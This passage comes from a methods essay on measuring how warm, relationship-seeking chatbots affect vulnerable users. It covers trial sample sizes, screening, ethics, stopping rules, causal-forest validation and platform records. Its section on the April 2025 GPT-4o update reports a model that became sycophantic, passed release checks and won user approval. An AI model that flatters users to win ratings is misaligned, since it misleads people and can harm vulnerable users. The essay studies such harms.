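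Screening excluded most candidates in two existing studies. *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a field study of chatbots for lonely people, screened 149 people by questionnaire, of whom 30 qualified and 26 finished. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, registered 2,293 people, of whom 117 qualified. Most exclusions in this trial were for reasons such as sex or incomplete answers. Of the 596 people who passed those checks, about one in five met the requirement for low wellbeing and low confidence in their own abilities.

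Screening errors can undo much of the gain. Suppose a questionnaire catches 90% of vulnerable users but also flags 5% of the rest. At 5% prevalence, only about half of the people it flags are vulnerable. The difference in effects between flagged and unflagged users falls from 8 points to 3.8, and a half-and-half trial needs about 3,400 users. A second interview for those flagged would probably cost less than recruiting the extra participants.

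Oversampling also distorts the estimate of the average effect. With equal groups, the raw average is (10 + 2)/2 = 6 points, although the average among all users is 2.4. Researchers can correct this by weighting each group's effect by its share of the population, if they know that share. But the weighted average is only as precise as one from a representative trial of about 430 people. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) advises choosing the sample to fit the purpose, because the best sample for detecting an effect in some people is not the best for estimating the average.

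### Getting more from each user

Cutting a vulnerability score into "vulnerable" and "other" can waste information. For any single moderator, the required sample is 4σ² × 7.85 divided by the variance in effects that the moderator explains. The table compares two ways of using a score v, spread evenly from 0 to 10, when the truth takes one of two forms:

| True pattern | Users needed with a straight line in v | Users needed comparing the top 5% with the rest |
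|---|---|---|
| Effect rises steadily, 1 + v | 1,500 | 10,600 |
| Effect is 10 in the top 5% and 2 elsewhere | 29,000 | 4,100 |

A graded vulnerability score is a large improvement if vulnerability is a matter of degree, but a serious mistake if harm begins only above a threshold. Researchers who don't know which is true can plan a test for each possibility and correct for running two tests.

Measuring the outcome both before and after the trial is a safer improvement. If the two scores have a correlation of r, adjusting for the earlier one multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With r = 0.7, the required sample falls from 4,100 users to 2,100. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for participants' emotional health before the trial, and their 95% interval for the effect on emotional health is about half as wide as a comparison of raw final scores would give, probably in large part because of the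 adjustment. The method helps less with outcomes such as attachment to a new assistant, which users can't have before they first use it.

Measuring users repeatedly also helps, but averaging their scores estimates the average effect over the trial, which can differ from the effect at the end. Averaging four weekly scores with a correlation of 0.6 between them cuts the number of users needed by 30% if the effect is constant. If the interaction instead grows steadily from 2 points in the first week to 8 in the fourth, its average is only 5, and the trial needs about 7,400 users, more than if it had measured only the final week. Such growth is plausible, since in the trial by Kirk and colleagues the gap in reliance between people discussing emotional topics and people discussing politics widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

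### Borrowing from other trials

Analyzing two trials like the invented one together would reduce the standard error of the interaction from 4.1 to 2.9 points and raise power from 50% to 79%. The trials would have to define vulnerability the same way, measure the same outcome and deliver a similar amount of warmth. The analysis should estimate the interaction within each trial and then average the estimates. Comparing vulnerable users in one trial with other users in another would lose the benefit of randomization.

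A Bayesian analysis can use less closely matched earlier evidence as a prior. Suppose an earlier trial estimated the interaction with a standard error of 5 points. If the same interaction applies to the new chatbot, that estimate adds as much information as about 1,350 extra users. If the true interactions might differ between products by around 5 points, it adds only as much as about 670. The second number depends on a judgement about how similar the products are, and the new trial can do little to check that judgement.

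In simulations from *Robust estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized trials leveraging external data*, two methods that used outside data raised the power to detect a moderator by about 10 to 20 percentage points without producing too many false positives. Simply pooling the data produced too many false positives when the outside population responded differently. *Data Integration for Estimating Subgroup-Specific Conditional Average Treatment Effects* (2026) used simulations to test an estimator that shrinks a trial's results towards outside information. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true group effects between 87% and 97% of the time. Better overall accuracy did not guarantee better accuracy for every group, and vulnerable users could be in a group whose estimates become less accurate.

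### Enrolling people whom a chatbot may harm

The statistically best sample puts more vulnerable users at risk than a representative one. The half-and-half trial places 196 vulnerable users in the warm arm, while the representative trial of 4,100 places about 103 there. A compromise with 300 vulnerable users and 570 others has the same 80% power and places 150 vulnerable users in the warm arm. Assigning only a third of the vulnerable users to warmth requires 338 of them but lowers the number exposed to 113.

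Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by excluding the people at greatest risk. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot of a mental-health chatbot, required symptoms of depression or anxiety but excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts that needed urgent care. *Customizing Emotional Support* excluded people who reported severe mental illness. These precautions are reasonable, but no estimator can recover the effect on the excluded people from these studies' data.

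Vulnerable people can already use these products, which is a reason to include more of them in a trial. If a company excludes them and then releases the warm version to everyone, it exposes far more of them, with no comparison arm and perhaps no monitoring. But a researcher who assigns a distressed person to a version suspected of harm is responsible for that choice in a way that a bystander is not. Consent is also less reliable when someone is lonely, needs the payment or has come to value the chatbot.

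It matters whether the trial adds to the risk people already face. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at a strength of 0.28, whereas attachment peaked at 0.5. A trial could cap warmth at today's typical level. It could also recruit vulnerable people who already use a warm assistant and randomly give half of them a plainer one. That design would estimate the effect of removing warmth, which may differ from the effect of introducing it. Losing a familiar companion can also be distressing.

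A trial needs at least consent and ethics approval. Fang and colleagues obtained both, including explicit consent to use conversation data, and Kirk and colleagues also monitored participants continuously. A trial that deliberately recruits vulnerable users needs a stopping rule as well, preferably applied by people who don't work for the developer.

The monitors of the 4,100-user trial could check the effect on vulnerable users once, halfway through. If the true effect is 10 points, a rule that stops the trial when the estimate is at least 2.8 standard errors above zero would stop it 40% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 2.2 standard errors would raise that to 64%. Both thresholds can keep the overall false-positive rate near 5%, but the lower one requires stronger evidence at the end of the trial. The lower threshold seems better for a serious harm, even though trials that stop early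 tend to overestimate the effect.

*A Unified Adaptive Enrichment Design for Power Enhancement* (2026) describes a classical adaptive design in which researchers look at the results halfway and then recruit only from the group with the larger estimated effect. This makes sense when the effect is a benefit, but when it is a harm, researchers following the same rule would recruit more people from the worst-affected group, which is the opposite of what is needed.

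The trial also needs a rule for withdrawing individual participants, for instance if they mention suicide or their symptoms worsen sharply. The researchers must keep measuring the outcomes of those who leave, if they agree. Suppose warmth raises reliance by 50 points in one vulnerable user in five and has no effect on the rest, which gives the average of 10. If the rule withdraws exactly those users and the analysis drops them, the estimated effect is zero.

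### Safer outcomes and what they miss

Trials are unlikely to measure the most serious harms directly. If one vulnerable user in 1,000 has a suicidal crisis in a month with the plain assistant, and warmth doubles that risk, detecting the increase with 80% power takes about 23,500 vulnerable users in each arm. Waiting for crises to accumulate would also be indefensible. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as reliance, attachment or mild changes in mood, and can stop the trial well before anyone becomes seriously unwell.

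Developers can also examine the chatbot before vulnerable people use it in a trial. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) evaluates companion chatbots with a rubric that six expert annotators reviewed, and practitioners from Singapore's suicide-prevention and mental-health services provided a clinical review. Developers can use such an evaluation to keep a plainly dangerous version out of a trial, but not to estimate how much a version that passes would change people's lives.

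Proxy measures can give conflicting results. Kirk and colleagues found better mood, which seems like a benefit, and stronger attachment, which seems like a risk, but no change in average emotional health. A shorter exposure is safer but may miss effects that take time to appear. A single conversation with a relationship-seeking model had no detectable effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later, but four weeks of conversations increased it.

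A proxy can even give the wrong sign for an effect. Fu (2024), in *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects*, follows the standard approach of dividing a total effect into a part that works through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. Suppose warmth raises vulnerable users' reliance by 10 points, and each extra point of reliance adds 0.1 points of distress, so warmth adds 1 point of distress through reliance. If a warm assistant's company also directly reduces distress by 2 points, the total effect is a reduction of 1 point, but a trial that measured only reliance would count these users as harmed. If warmth instead directly added 2 points of distress, the total would be an increase of 3 points, and the same trial would miss two thirds of the harm.

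## Whether estimated differences hold up in new data

A model can seem to rank users well in the trial it was fitted to and still fail to rank new users. GATES and RATE test for this by checking whether outcomes differ more between the randomized arms among held-out users with higher predicted effects. None of the chatbot trials described so far has reported this check, so the best evidence comes from medicine and social policy.

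### Why the training data look so good

Suppose warmth adds 2 points of reliance for everyone in the invented trial, and a very flexible T-learner has partly memorized the scores of its training users. A user in the warm arm who happened to score high raises the warm-arm prediction for similar people, so that user's predicted effect is high. The predicted effect is low for a user in the plain arm who happened to score high, because that score raises the plain-arm prediction instead.

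In the extreme case, the ranking depends entirely on memorized noise. The top half then contains the users of the warm chatbot who scored above their arm's mean and the users of the plain chatbot who scored below theirs. If scores have a standard deviation of 20, the training data show an effect of about 34 points in the top half and −30 in the bottom half, while held-out data show an effect of 2 points in both.

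A large gap between training and test results is a sign that the model memorized noise in the training data. It doesn't prove that effects are the same for everyone, because such a model can still rank new users by effect better than chance. The test result therefore matters more than the size of the gap.

### A random split, a new site and a new trial

In a random split, the held-out users come from the same recruitment drive and talked to the same model in the same weeks as the other users, so testing on them can expose chance patterns but not patterns peculiar to that trial. Holding out a whole site, such as one country or one recruitment platform, also tests whether the ranking depends on where the users came from. A new trial usually also changes the chatbot, the length of use and some of the questions.

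When a ranking of users by estimated effect fails on a random split of the data, the failure can be explained without a difference between populations, because both parts of the split come from the same one. A ranking that passes this test but fails in a new trial may describe real differences that don't carry over to that trial.

### Seventeen methods on two stroke trials

The largest direct test appears to be *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025), which used two trials of aspirin soon after a stroke. The International Stroke Trial randomly assigned 19,435 patients to two weeks of aspirin or none, and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial assigned 21,106 patients to four weeks of aspirin or a placebo. Both recorded the same 16 characteristics beforehand, including age, sex, blood pressure and level of consciousness.

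The researchers fitted 17 methods, including S-, T-, X- and DR-learners, a causal forest, a Bayesian causal forest and two neural networks. They trained each on a random two thirds of a trial and tested it on the rest. They also split the International trial by geography, split a merged dataset, and trained on each trial and tested on the other. For the merged and cross-trial tests, they switched the outcome from death or dependency to early death, which the two trials had measured at more similar times.

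One measure, c-for-benefit, matches each treated patient with an untreated patient who has a similar predicted effect. A pair counts as a benefit if only the untreated patient had the bad outcome, and as a harm if only the treated patient did. The score is the share of comparisons between pairs in which the pair with the larger predicted benefit also had the larger observed benefit, so guessing gives 0.5. A second measure, a pseudo R², groups patients by predicted effect and compares predicted with observed effects. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than predicting the average effect for everyone scores 0.

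These are results from the International trial, for death or dependency after six months:

| Method | c-for-benefit, training | c-for-benefit, test | Pseudo R², training | Pseudo R², test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner, logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.14 | −0.64 |
| T-learner, logistic regression | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −1.70 |
| T-learner, random forest | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.25 | −5.86 |
| X-learner, random forest | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −4.56 |
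| X-learner, BART | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| DR-learner, random forest | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.54 | −5.36 |
| Causal forest | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

The T-learner with random forests ranked its training patients almost perfectly but its test patients no better than chance. Of the 16 methods with a pseudo R², 14 did worse in the test data than a model that gives everyone the average effect. The geographical split and the Chinese trial produced similar failures. Training on the Chinese trial and testing on the International one produced only negative pseudo R² values.

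The X-learner with BART is an exception, since its pseudo R² was about 0.43 in both training and test data. With 17 methods, one good result could be luck. Its pseudo R² fell to −3.2 when it was trained on the Chinese trial and tested on the International one, although that test also used a different outcome.

Many of the models predicted well which patients were likely to die or become dependent, but not which patients aspirin would help. Checking only that a model predicts reliance accurately therefore does not show a developer whether it can predict the effect of warmth.

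### What the failure could mean

Chen and colleagues conclude that the methods are not yet reliable enough for decisions about individual patients. But the methods may have failed to rank patients usefully because aspirin helps nearly everyone by about the same small amount, which would leave no useful ranking to find. The table fits this explanation fairly well, because the causal forest and the Bayesian causal forest, which predicted little variation, scored close to 0, while more flexible methods scored far below 0. Even so, a method that reports large differences where there are none would mislead a developer.

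The test could also have missed moderate variation in aspirin's effect. Suppose 60% of patients have a bad outcome without aspirin, and aspirin lowers that risk by 5 percentage points in half of them and not at all in the rest. With about 6,100 test patients, the estimated difference in effect between the halves has a standard error of 2.5 points. Even if a model sorted every patient correctly, that difference would be statistically significant in only about half of such tests.

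The measures are also open to dispute. Chen and colleagues treat c-for-benefit scores closer to 1 as better, but the perfect model in this example would score only about 0.515, because chance largely decides which patient in a pair does worse. Two methods in the table scored higher than that on test data, but with a standard error of roughly 0.01 and 17 methods to choose from, those scores could be due to chance.

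The pseudo R² has the opposite weakness. It compares a model's errors with how much the observed effects vary between groups, so when those effects hardly vary, any overconfident model gets a hugely negative score. On a third measure, a version of c-for-benefit that uses modeled probabilities in place of matched pairs, most methods scored almost the same in training and test data. The logistic T-learner, for example, scored 0.553 in training and 0.551 in testing. This measure probably reflects the fitted model more than the patients' actual responses.

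The paper's simulations can answer part of the objection about measures. Each simulated trial had 20,000 patients and known effects that varied with the patients' characteristics. Logistic T-learners recovered those effects, and plots of their results looked alike in training and test data. The causal forest and the T-learner with random forests did badly, and the plots showed this. So the plots can distinguish a good model from a bad one, at least when effects vary enough. This evidence applies to the plots, not the numerical scores. The logistic methods also had an advantage because the simulated outcomes followed a logistic formula.

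The simulations can't show whether aspirin's effect varies, because the researchers chose how much the simulated effects varied. A simulated trial with a constant effect, or with differences of a few percentage points, would have been a more useful comparison. The models failed in another simulation, where the researchers gave them only six characteristics that had almost no bearing on the effects. The models might therefore have failed on the real trials because nobody recorded the characteristics that matter.

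Even when individual effects can't be predicted, effects may still differ between broad groups. Predicting an effect for every combination of 16 characteristics is much harder than comparing two groups of several thousand people. The paper does give some evidence against differences between one kind of broad group. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the researchers grouped patients by whether a logistic T-learner predicted that aspirin would help or harm them, and the pattern in the training data did not hold in the held-out data. They did not test groups that a doctor might name beforehand.

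### Groups that keep coming back

Subgroup trees are meant to find broad groups. Researchers often check them by repeating the analysis on many random splits and seeing whether the same characteristic comes first each time. Kuriabov and colleagues showed that such consistency can be misleading, using the HIV trial in which their own method found no subgroups.

The trial compared one drug with combinations of drugs in 2,139 patients and measured the change in CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. The researchers ran several tree methods 50 times, each time building the trees on a random 80% of the patients. Virtual Twins, which fits a small tree to the output of a random forest, split first on the initial CD4 count in 34 of the 50 runs. A tree fitted directly to noisy estimates of each patient's effect split first on months of earlier treatment in all 50.

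Each method gave consistent results, but the methods disagreed with each other. Direct interaction tests supported neither method's result (p = 0.67 for CD4 count and 0.27 for earlier treatment), and a joint test of all 12 characteristics gave p = 0.44. Kuriabov and colleagues call this a "stable false discovery".

A chance pattern in the full trial turns up in nearly all random splits of it because the splits reuse the same patients. Any two random samples of 80% share about four fifths of their patients. Repeated splits can therefore show whether a result depends on a few patients, but not whether it would reappear in new ones.

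When Kuriabov and colleagues used the distillation tree proposed by Huang, Tang and Kenney, it divided the patients into about 11 groups on average, and its first split varied between CD4 count, weight and earlier treatment. Yet Huang and colleagues report stable, clinically relevant subgroups in the same trial. They could both be right about stability, because they assessed it differently. Huang and colleagues choose the underlying model by how similar its groups are from one sample to the next, whereas Kuriabov and colleagues always used a causal forest and looked at the first split. Trees with different first splits can still produce similar groups. But neither kind of stability shows that the drugs' effects differ between the groups.

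The trial can't show that patients benefit equally, either. When Kuriabov and colleagues added an artificial subgroup to simulated outcomes, their method began to detect it only when the difference in effects was twice the average effect, and found it about half the time when the difference was three times the average. If half the patients had received the whole benefit and the others none, the method would probably have reported no subgroups.

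The characteristic that appears to matter most can also depend on the outcome. In a colon cancer trial with 563 patients, trees fitted to noisy effect estimates split first on sex in 30 of 50 splits of the data when the outcome was recurrence. When the outcome was death, they split first on nodal status (whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes), again in 30 of 50. A direct test gave some support for sex (p = 0.052, one of nine characteristics) but none for nodal status on either outcome. Likewise, a chatbot researcher who switches the outcome from reliance to mood could get a different vulnerable group from the same users.

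### One success out of three in a summer-jobs program

Results were more encouraging for Chicago's summer-jobs program for disadvantaged young people. Davis and Heller (2017), in *Using Causal Forests to Predict Treatment Heterogeneity*, trained a causal forest on part of the data from two randomized trials and checked whether young people with larger predicted effects responded more to the program in the remaining data. Some results changed depending on how the data were split.

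Davis and Heller therefore changed the method in a longer analysis, *Rethinking the Benefits of Youth Employment Programs* (2020). They used all 6,850 young people and predicted the program's effect on each person using only trees grown without that person's data. They also raised the number of trees from 25,000 to 100,000. Predictions from two runs of the smaller forest had a correlation above 0.99, but people near a cutoff still changed groups between runs. The extra trees reduced the number who changed groups by 50 to 75%.

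The forest's predicted differences held up for one of three outcomes. Taking part raised employment by 14 percentage points among the quarter of young people with the largest predicted gains in employment, significantly more than among everyone else. The average effect on employment was about 3 points and not significant. For violent-crime arrests and staying in school, the quarter with the largest predicted benefits did not respond significantly differently from the rest.

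The average effect on an outcome was a poor guide to whether the forest could predict who would benefit. The program clearly reduced violent-crime arrests in the first year, by about 35%, but the forest couldn't predict who would benefit. It could predict who would benefit in employment, even though the average effect there was close to zero. A simpler model, a regression with interactions between treatment and the same characteristics, failed to predict employment effects in held-out data.

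The employment result still needs to be tested in a new trial. The standard errors don't account for mistakes in the forest's predictions, and Davis and Heller describe the forest as a way to generate hypotheses. The fall in violence appeared separately in the 2012 and 2013 trials, but the forest was trained on both together, so nobody has shown that a ranking learned from one year works in the other.

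### How far this applies to chatbots

Chatbot trials are much smaller. If the invented trial holds out a third of its 2,000 users, the difference in effects between the top and bottom halves of the ranking has a standard error of 3.1 points. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 8.7 points, or 0.43 standard deviations. The stroke trial's held-out third could detect a difference one third that size, in standard deviations. Cross-fitting, which tests every user, lowers the required difference in the chatbot trial to about 5 points, but only if the forest ranks users well after training on so few users.

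A failed check in a chatbot trial is therefore weak evidence that a trait affects everyone equally, but it is still a good reason not to use the ranking. A flexible method that fit noise in data from 13,000 stroke patients is unlikely to do better with 1,300 chatbot users, unless the effects vary much more among those users.

The stroke results may be too pessimistic a guide to whether estimated differences between chatbot users will hold up in new data. Aspirin is a fixed dose of one chemical, whereas chatbot users partly determine how much warmth they receive. Chatbot researchers can also ask about loneliness or attachment, which they have reason to think matter, instead of relying on routine clinical records. A reliance score from 0 to 100, adjusted for an earlier score where one exists, gives more information about each person than a yes-or-no outcome. The jobs program is probably a closer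 comparison, because its effect also depends on how people behave and on what they would otherwise have done.

A difference based on a broad characteristic is more likely to hold up in new data than a detailed ranking of users. In the AI co-writing experiments, low familiarity with the topic predicted a larger effect than the placebo's in two separate samples, and finding this did not require a causal forest. Checking a result in a second sample is a stronger test than splitting one sample 50 times.

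The two stroke trials both tested aspirin, though at different doses, but a company may retrain its chatbot between one trial and the next. Even if a ranking holds up in a random split and at a new site, it describes responses to one version of the chatbot, and researchers would have to test it again when that version changes.

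## What records of real chatbot use add

A chatbot company can follow far more people than any trial can, and it can see what they do when nobody has recruited or paid them. Its records also cover groups that are hard to recruit, such as people in a psychotic episode. But users choose how to use the chatbot, the company rarely knows how lonely or distressed they were beforehand, and the records contain little about their lives outside the chat.

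Comparing voice and text conversations in ChatGPT's records can be misleading because users choose which to use. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers on 398,707 conversations to detect emotional cues, such as affectionate language or requests for support. Most cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the randomized trial by OpenAI and MIT, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional cues. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice. A causal forest fitted to the platform's records would not solve this problem, because it can adjust only for characteristics that the company has recorded.

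### Where emotional use is concentrated

The main platform analysis by Phang and colleagues covered over 3 million conversations. (The abstract of the paper's first version gives over 4 million, but its main text gives 3 million.) To protect privacy, only software read the conversations. The researchers followed "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day, and compared them with a random sample of that mode's users.

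About 6,000 of the power users spoke mostly English. For most cues, the majority of these users showed the cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. It appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations.

That top tenth is about 600 people from a group selected for heavy use, so the result doesn't show what share of all ChatGPT users have emotional conversations. The researchers also ranked users separately for each cue, so the most affectionate tenth and the tenth who most often sought support may be different people. Someone who rarely uses ChatGPT but turns to it in a crisis would probably not be among the power users.

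Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 survey responses. Power users were slightly more likely than the random sample to call ChatGPT a friend, though few people in either group did. The survey appeared as an optional pop-up on the website, but voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey missed many of the people the study was about.

When the researchers tracked power users over time, emotional cues mostly stayed level or became less frequent, but they kept increasing in a small group. The records aren't enough to tell whether the chatbot or something in these people's lives caused the increase. Randomly assigning the chatbot's personality would distinguish these two causes.

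### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of risk. The table converts them into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users reported in The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Some people appear in more than one row.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
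|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including less explicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates of the share of users who show distress. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no such estimates. The figures OpenAI released on teenagers in October 2026 describe how they use ChatGPT, including how long they spend on it and how they respond to break reminders. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that fewer than 2% of them chat for over three hours without a break.

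Two other figures for emotional use are much higher because they count something else, and neither measures how many people are in danger. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude are emotional, and a survey in which 24% of American adults reported using chatbots for mental health.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, partly because detecting rare conditions produces many false positives. Suppose 70 of every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 63 users correctly and 100 wrongly. The estimated share would be 0.16% instead of 0.07%, and 61% of the flagged users would not have shown these signs.

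Even a perfect count would not show how many people the chatbot had harmed, since many would have been unwell without it. Reports of individual cases have the same limitation. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 such reports, 102 of which involved delusions. The collection has no comparison group, but it helps researchers choose what to measure. Where the length of use was known, the median was 12 months, far longer than any of the trials described so far. Loss of insight, meaning that people no longer recognize their beliefs as mistaken, appeared in 60% of reports from other people but only 22% of first-hand reports. A survey that asks users to describe their own state could therefore miss some of the worst cases.

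### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks. The model did well on automated tests of its behavior, but none of the automated tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which randomly give some users the new version, people seemed to like it. These tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

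Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded positively, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

An average over users could easily hide harm to a small group. Suppose an update raises the approval rate by 2 percentage points among most users but lowers it by 30 points among the 0.15% who are strongly attached to the chatbot. The average still rises by 1.95 points.

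Breaking the results down by group might not have helped, because a harmed user may approve of the chatbot. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, for example, sycophancy increased trust. If vulnerable users particularly enjoy agreement, even an accurate causal forest for thumbs-up ratings would rank them as the people who benefit most from sycophancy, because it estimates effects on approval, not harm.

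The ratings were also a poor independent check, because the update had been trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. A model trained partly to win approval is likely to get good ratings whether or not it is good for people. OpenAI believes that adding this data, along with other changes, weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

Short tests add to the problem. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For instance, relationship-seeking models in the trial by Kirk and colleagues lost much of their extra appeal over the month.

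None of this shows how many people the update harmed, or whether some groups fared worse than others. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and faces at least 13 lawsuits over harm the model allegedly caused. The lawsuits concern the model in general, not only the few days of the April update, and the reported cases do not by themselves prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

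### Companion users before and after

Researchers outside the companies have had to rely on public posts and surveys. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied 1,984 Reddit users who wrote about their Replika companion. They compared what each person posted in the year before their first post in a Replika forum with what they posted in the year after. For comparison, they matched these people with Reddit users who discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT, users who discussed voice assistants, and users who discussed neither. They based the matches on earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress.

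Their difference-in-differences estimate is

(Replika users after − before) − (comparison users after − before).

The share of posts expressing loneliness rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points relative to the three comparison groups, and the share expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Both increases were significant in every comparison.

These are effects of Replika only if both groups in each comparison would have changed by the same amount had nobody used it. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups' trends were similar beforehand. But people may turn to a companion just as their lives get worse. One of the users they interviewed had modeled a chatbot on a partner who had died. If bereavement leads to both lonely posts and Replika use, the method attributes the loneliness to Replika. The date of the first forum post is also an imperfect starting point, because some people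 had probably used Replika for months by then.

The matching may have created part of the result. Expressions of loneliness hardly changed among the Replika users but fell in all three comparison groups. Suppose a typical comparison user expresses loneliness in 1% of posts, and the researchers match a Replika user at 3% with a comparison user who reached 3% in one bad year. The comparison user will probably fall back towards 1%, which would make Replika look harmful even if it had no effect. Checking earlier trends can't rule this out, because the drop comes afterwards.

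A survey can measure wellbeing more directly. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who initially used the chatbots more intensively did not have significantly lower wellbeing at the follow-up, after adjustment for their initial wellbeing and later use. But they tended to remain heavy users, and heavier use at the follow-up was associated with lower wellbeing. This indirect link was small, with one standard deviation more use at the start predicting 0.03 standard deviations lower wellbeing a year later.

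Heavier users spent less time with others in person, so the researchers suggest that chatbots displace that time. However, they measured later use, time with others and later wellbeing in the same survey. People who became depressed during the year may have withdrawn from friends and then used the chatbot more. To read the result as causal, we must assume that chatbot use affected wellbeing, not the reverse, and that nothing unmeasured affected both.

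It also requires an assumption about the 63% who did not return. Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and less intensive use than the rest. Zhang and colleagues used a standard correction for dropout, but it depends on a correct model of who returns and can't remove all bias from factors they did not measure.

Both studies are useful warnings about long-term use, but neither compares two chatbot personalities or estimates which users would be better off with a different one.

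### What a platform A/B test would need

A company could answer that question with the randomized comparison it already uses for updates. It would have to assign whole accounts, not single conversations, to a warm or plain version and keep both versions unchanged for months. It would record user characteristics before assignment, then use a regression or a causal forest to estimate the interaction between those characteristics and the assigned version.

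Sample size would rarely be an obstacle. Even for a group that makes up 0.07% of users, detecting an interaction of 8 points takes 280,000 people, or 0.035% of 800 million users. With the imperfect classifier described above, the difference between flagged and unflagged users shrinks to 3.1 points, and the test needs about 810,000 people, or about one user in a thousand.

Good measures of outcomes are harder to obtain. Time spent with the chatbot is ambiguous, since a person who stops using it may have recovered or may be in crisis. Classifiers applied to the chatbot's messages partly measure the treatment, because a warm chatbot expresses more affection whatever the user does. The user's messages are a better source, but a warm chatbot may lead people to confide more without making them more distressed. OpenAI's estimate that a later update cut undesired responses by 65% to 80% is also about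 what the model wrote, not how people fared afterwards.

The test therefore needs to measure some outcomes outside the chat, such as loneliness, sleep, distress and time spent with other people, after several months. Most of these require a survey, which creates another risk of bias. If warmth keeps attached users on the platform and only active users see the survey, the respondents in the two arms are no longer comparable. The company should contact everyone it assigned to either arm, including those who have left, and report response rates for each arm.

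### Consent and inferred vulnerability

Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about experiments on emotional wellbeing and opt in to them. Companies already change chatbots' personalities without asking users, which is a good reason to test changes on a small group before release but doesn't justify testing in secret. The GPT-4o update went out when, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and a small test would have exposed far fewer of them. If participants are randomized after they consent, the comparison between arms remains valid, but the results may not apply to people who declined, because volunteers may differ from other users.

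A company could infer vulnerability from earlier chats instead of asking users about it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, surveyed 168 young adults and analyzed 19,930 short messages from those who supplied usable chat histories. People with more attachment anxiety, which includes a fear of abandonment, used more emotional words and referred to themselves more often. The researchers warn that even requests for homework help could reveal this trait. A company could use such inferences to protect anxious users or to exploit them, although correlations across a group don't mean that it can classify individuals accurately.

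Inferring users' traits from their chats also makes meaningful consent difficult. The most efficient test would recruit half its participants from users flagged for signs of psychosis, which reduces the number of participants needed from 810,000 to about 5,300. If one in ten people agreed to take part, finding enough flagged users would require scanning the chats of about 16 million people before asking any of them for consent.

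A company can find users with more common kinds of vulnerability by asking them, without reading anyone's chats. If one user in twenty is severely lonely, a trial needs about 4,100 volunteers who answer a questionnaire before assignment. Even if only 1% of those invited agreed, inviting 410,000 people would be enough.

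## From estimates to rules for which users get which personality

A company that knows how warmth affects different users still has to decide who gets the warm version. It can use a deployment rule, which assigns versions based on user characteristics known beforehand. The rule can be as simple as "warm for everyone", or "plain for anyone who reports severe loneliness at sign-up and warm for the rest". The company can estimate roughly how well a rule would work using data from any trial that randomized warmth, even if the rule was devised after the trial.

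### The value of a rule

To compare rules, we need a single score for how well each user fares. *Who should be treated?* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2017) allows this score to be any known function of several outcomes, minus costs. Suppose a company combines mood, reliance and time spent with friends into a benefit score from 0 to 100, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. Warmth raises the score by 1 point for most users and lowers it by 8 points for the vulnerable 5%.

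Let d(x) be 1 if the rule gives the warm version to users with characteristics x, and 0 if it gives them the plain one. The rule's value is the mean score if the company applied it to everybody:

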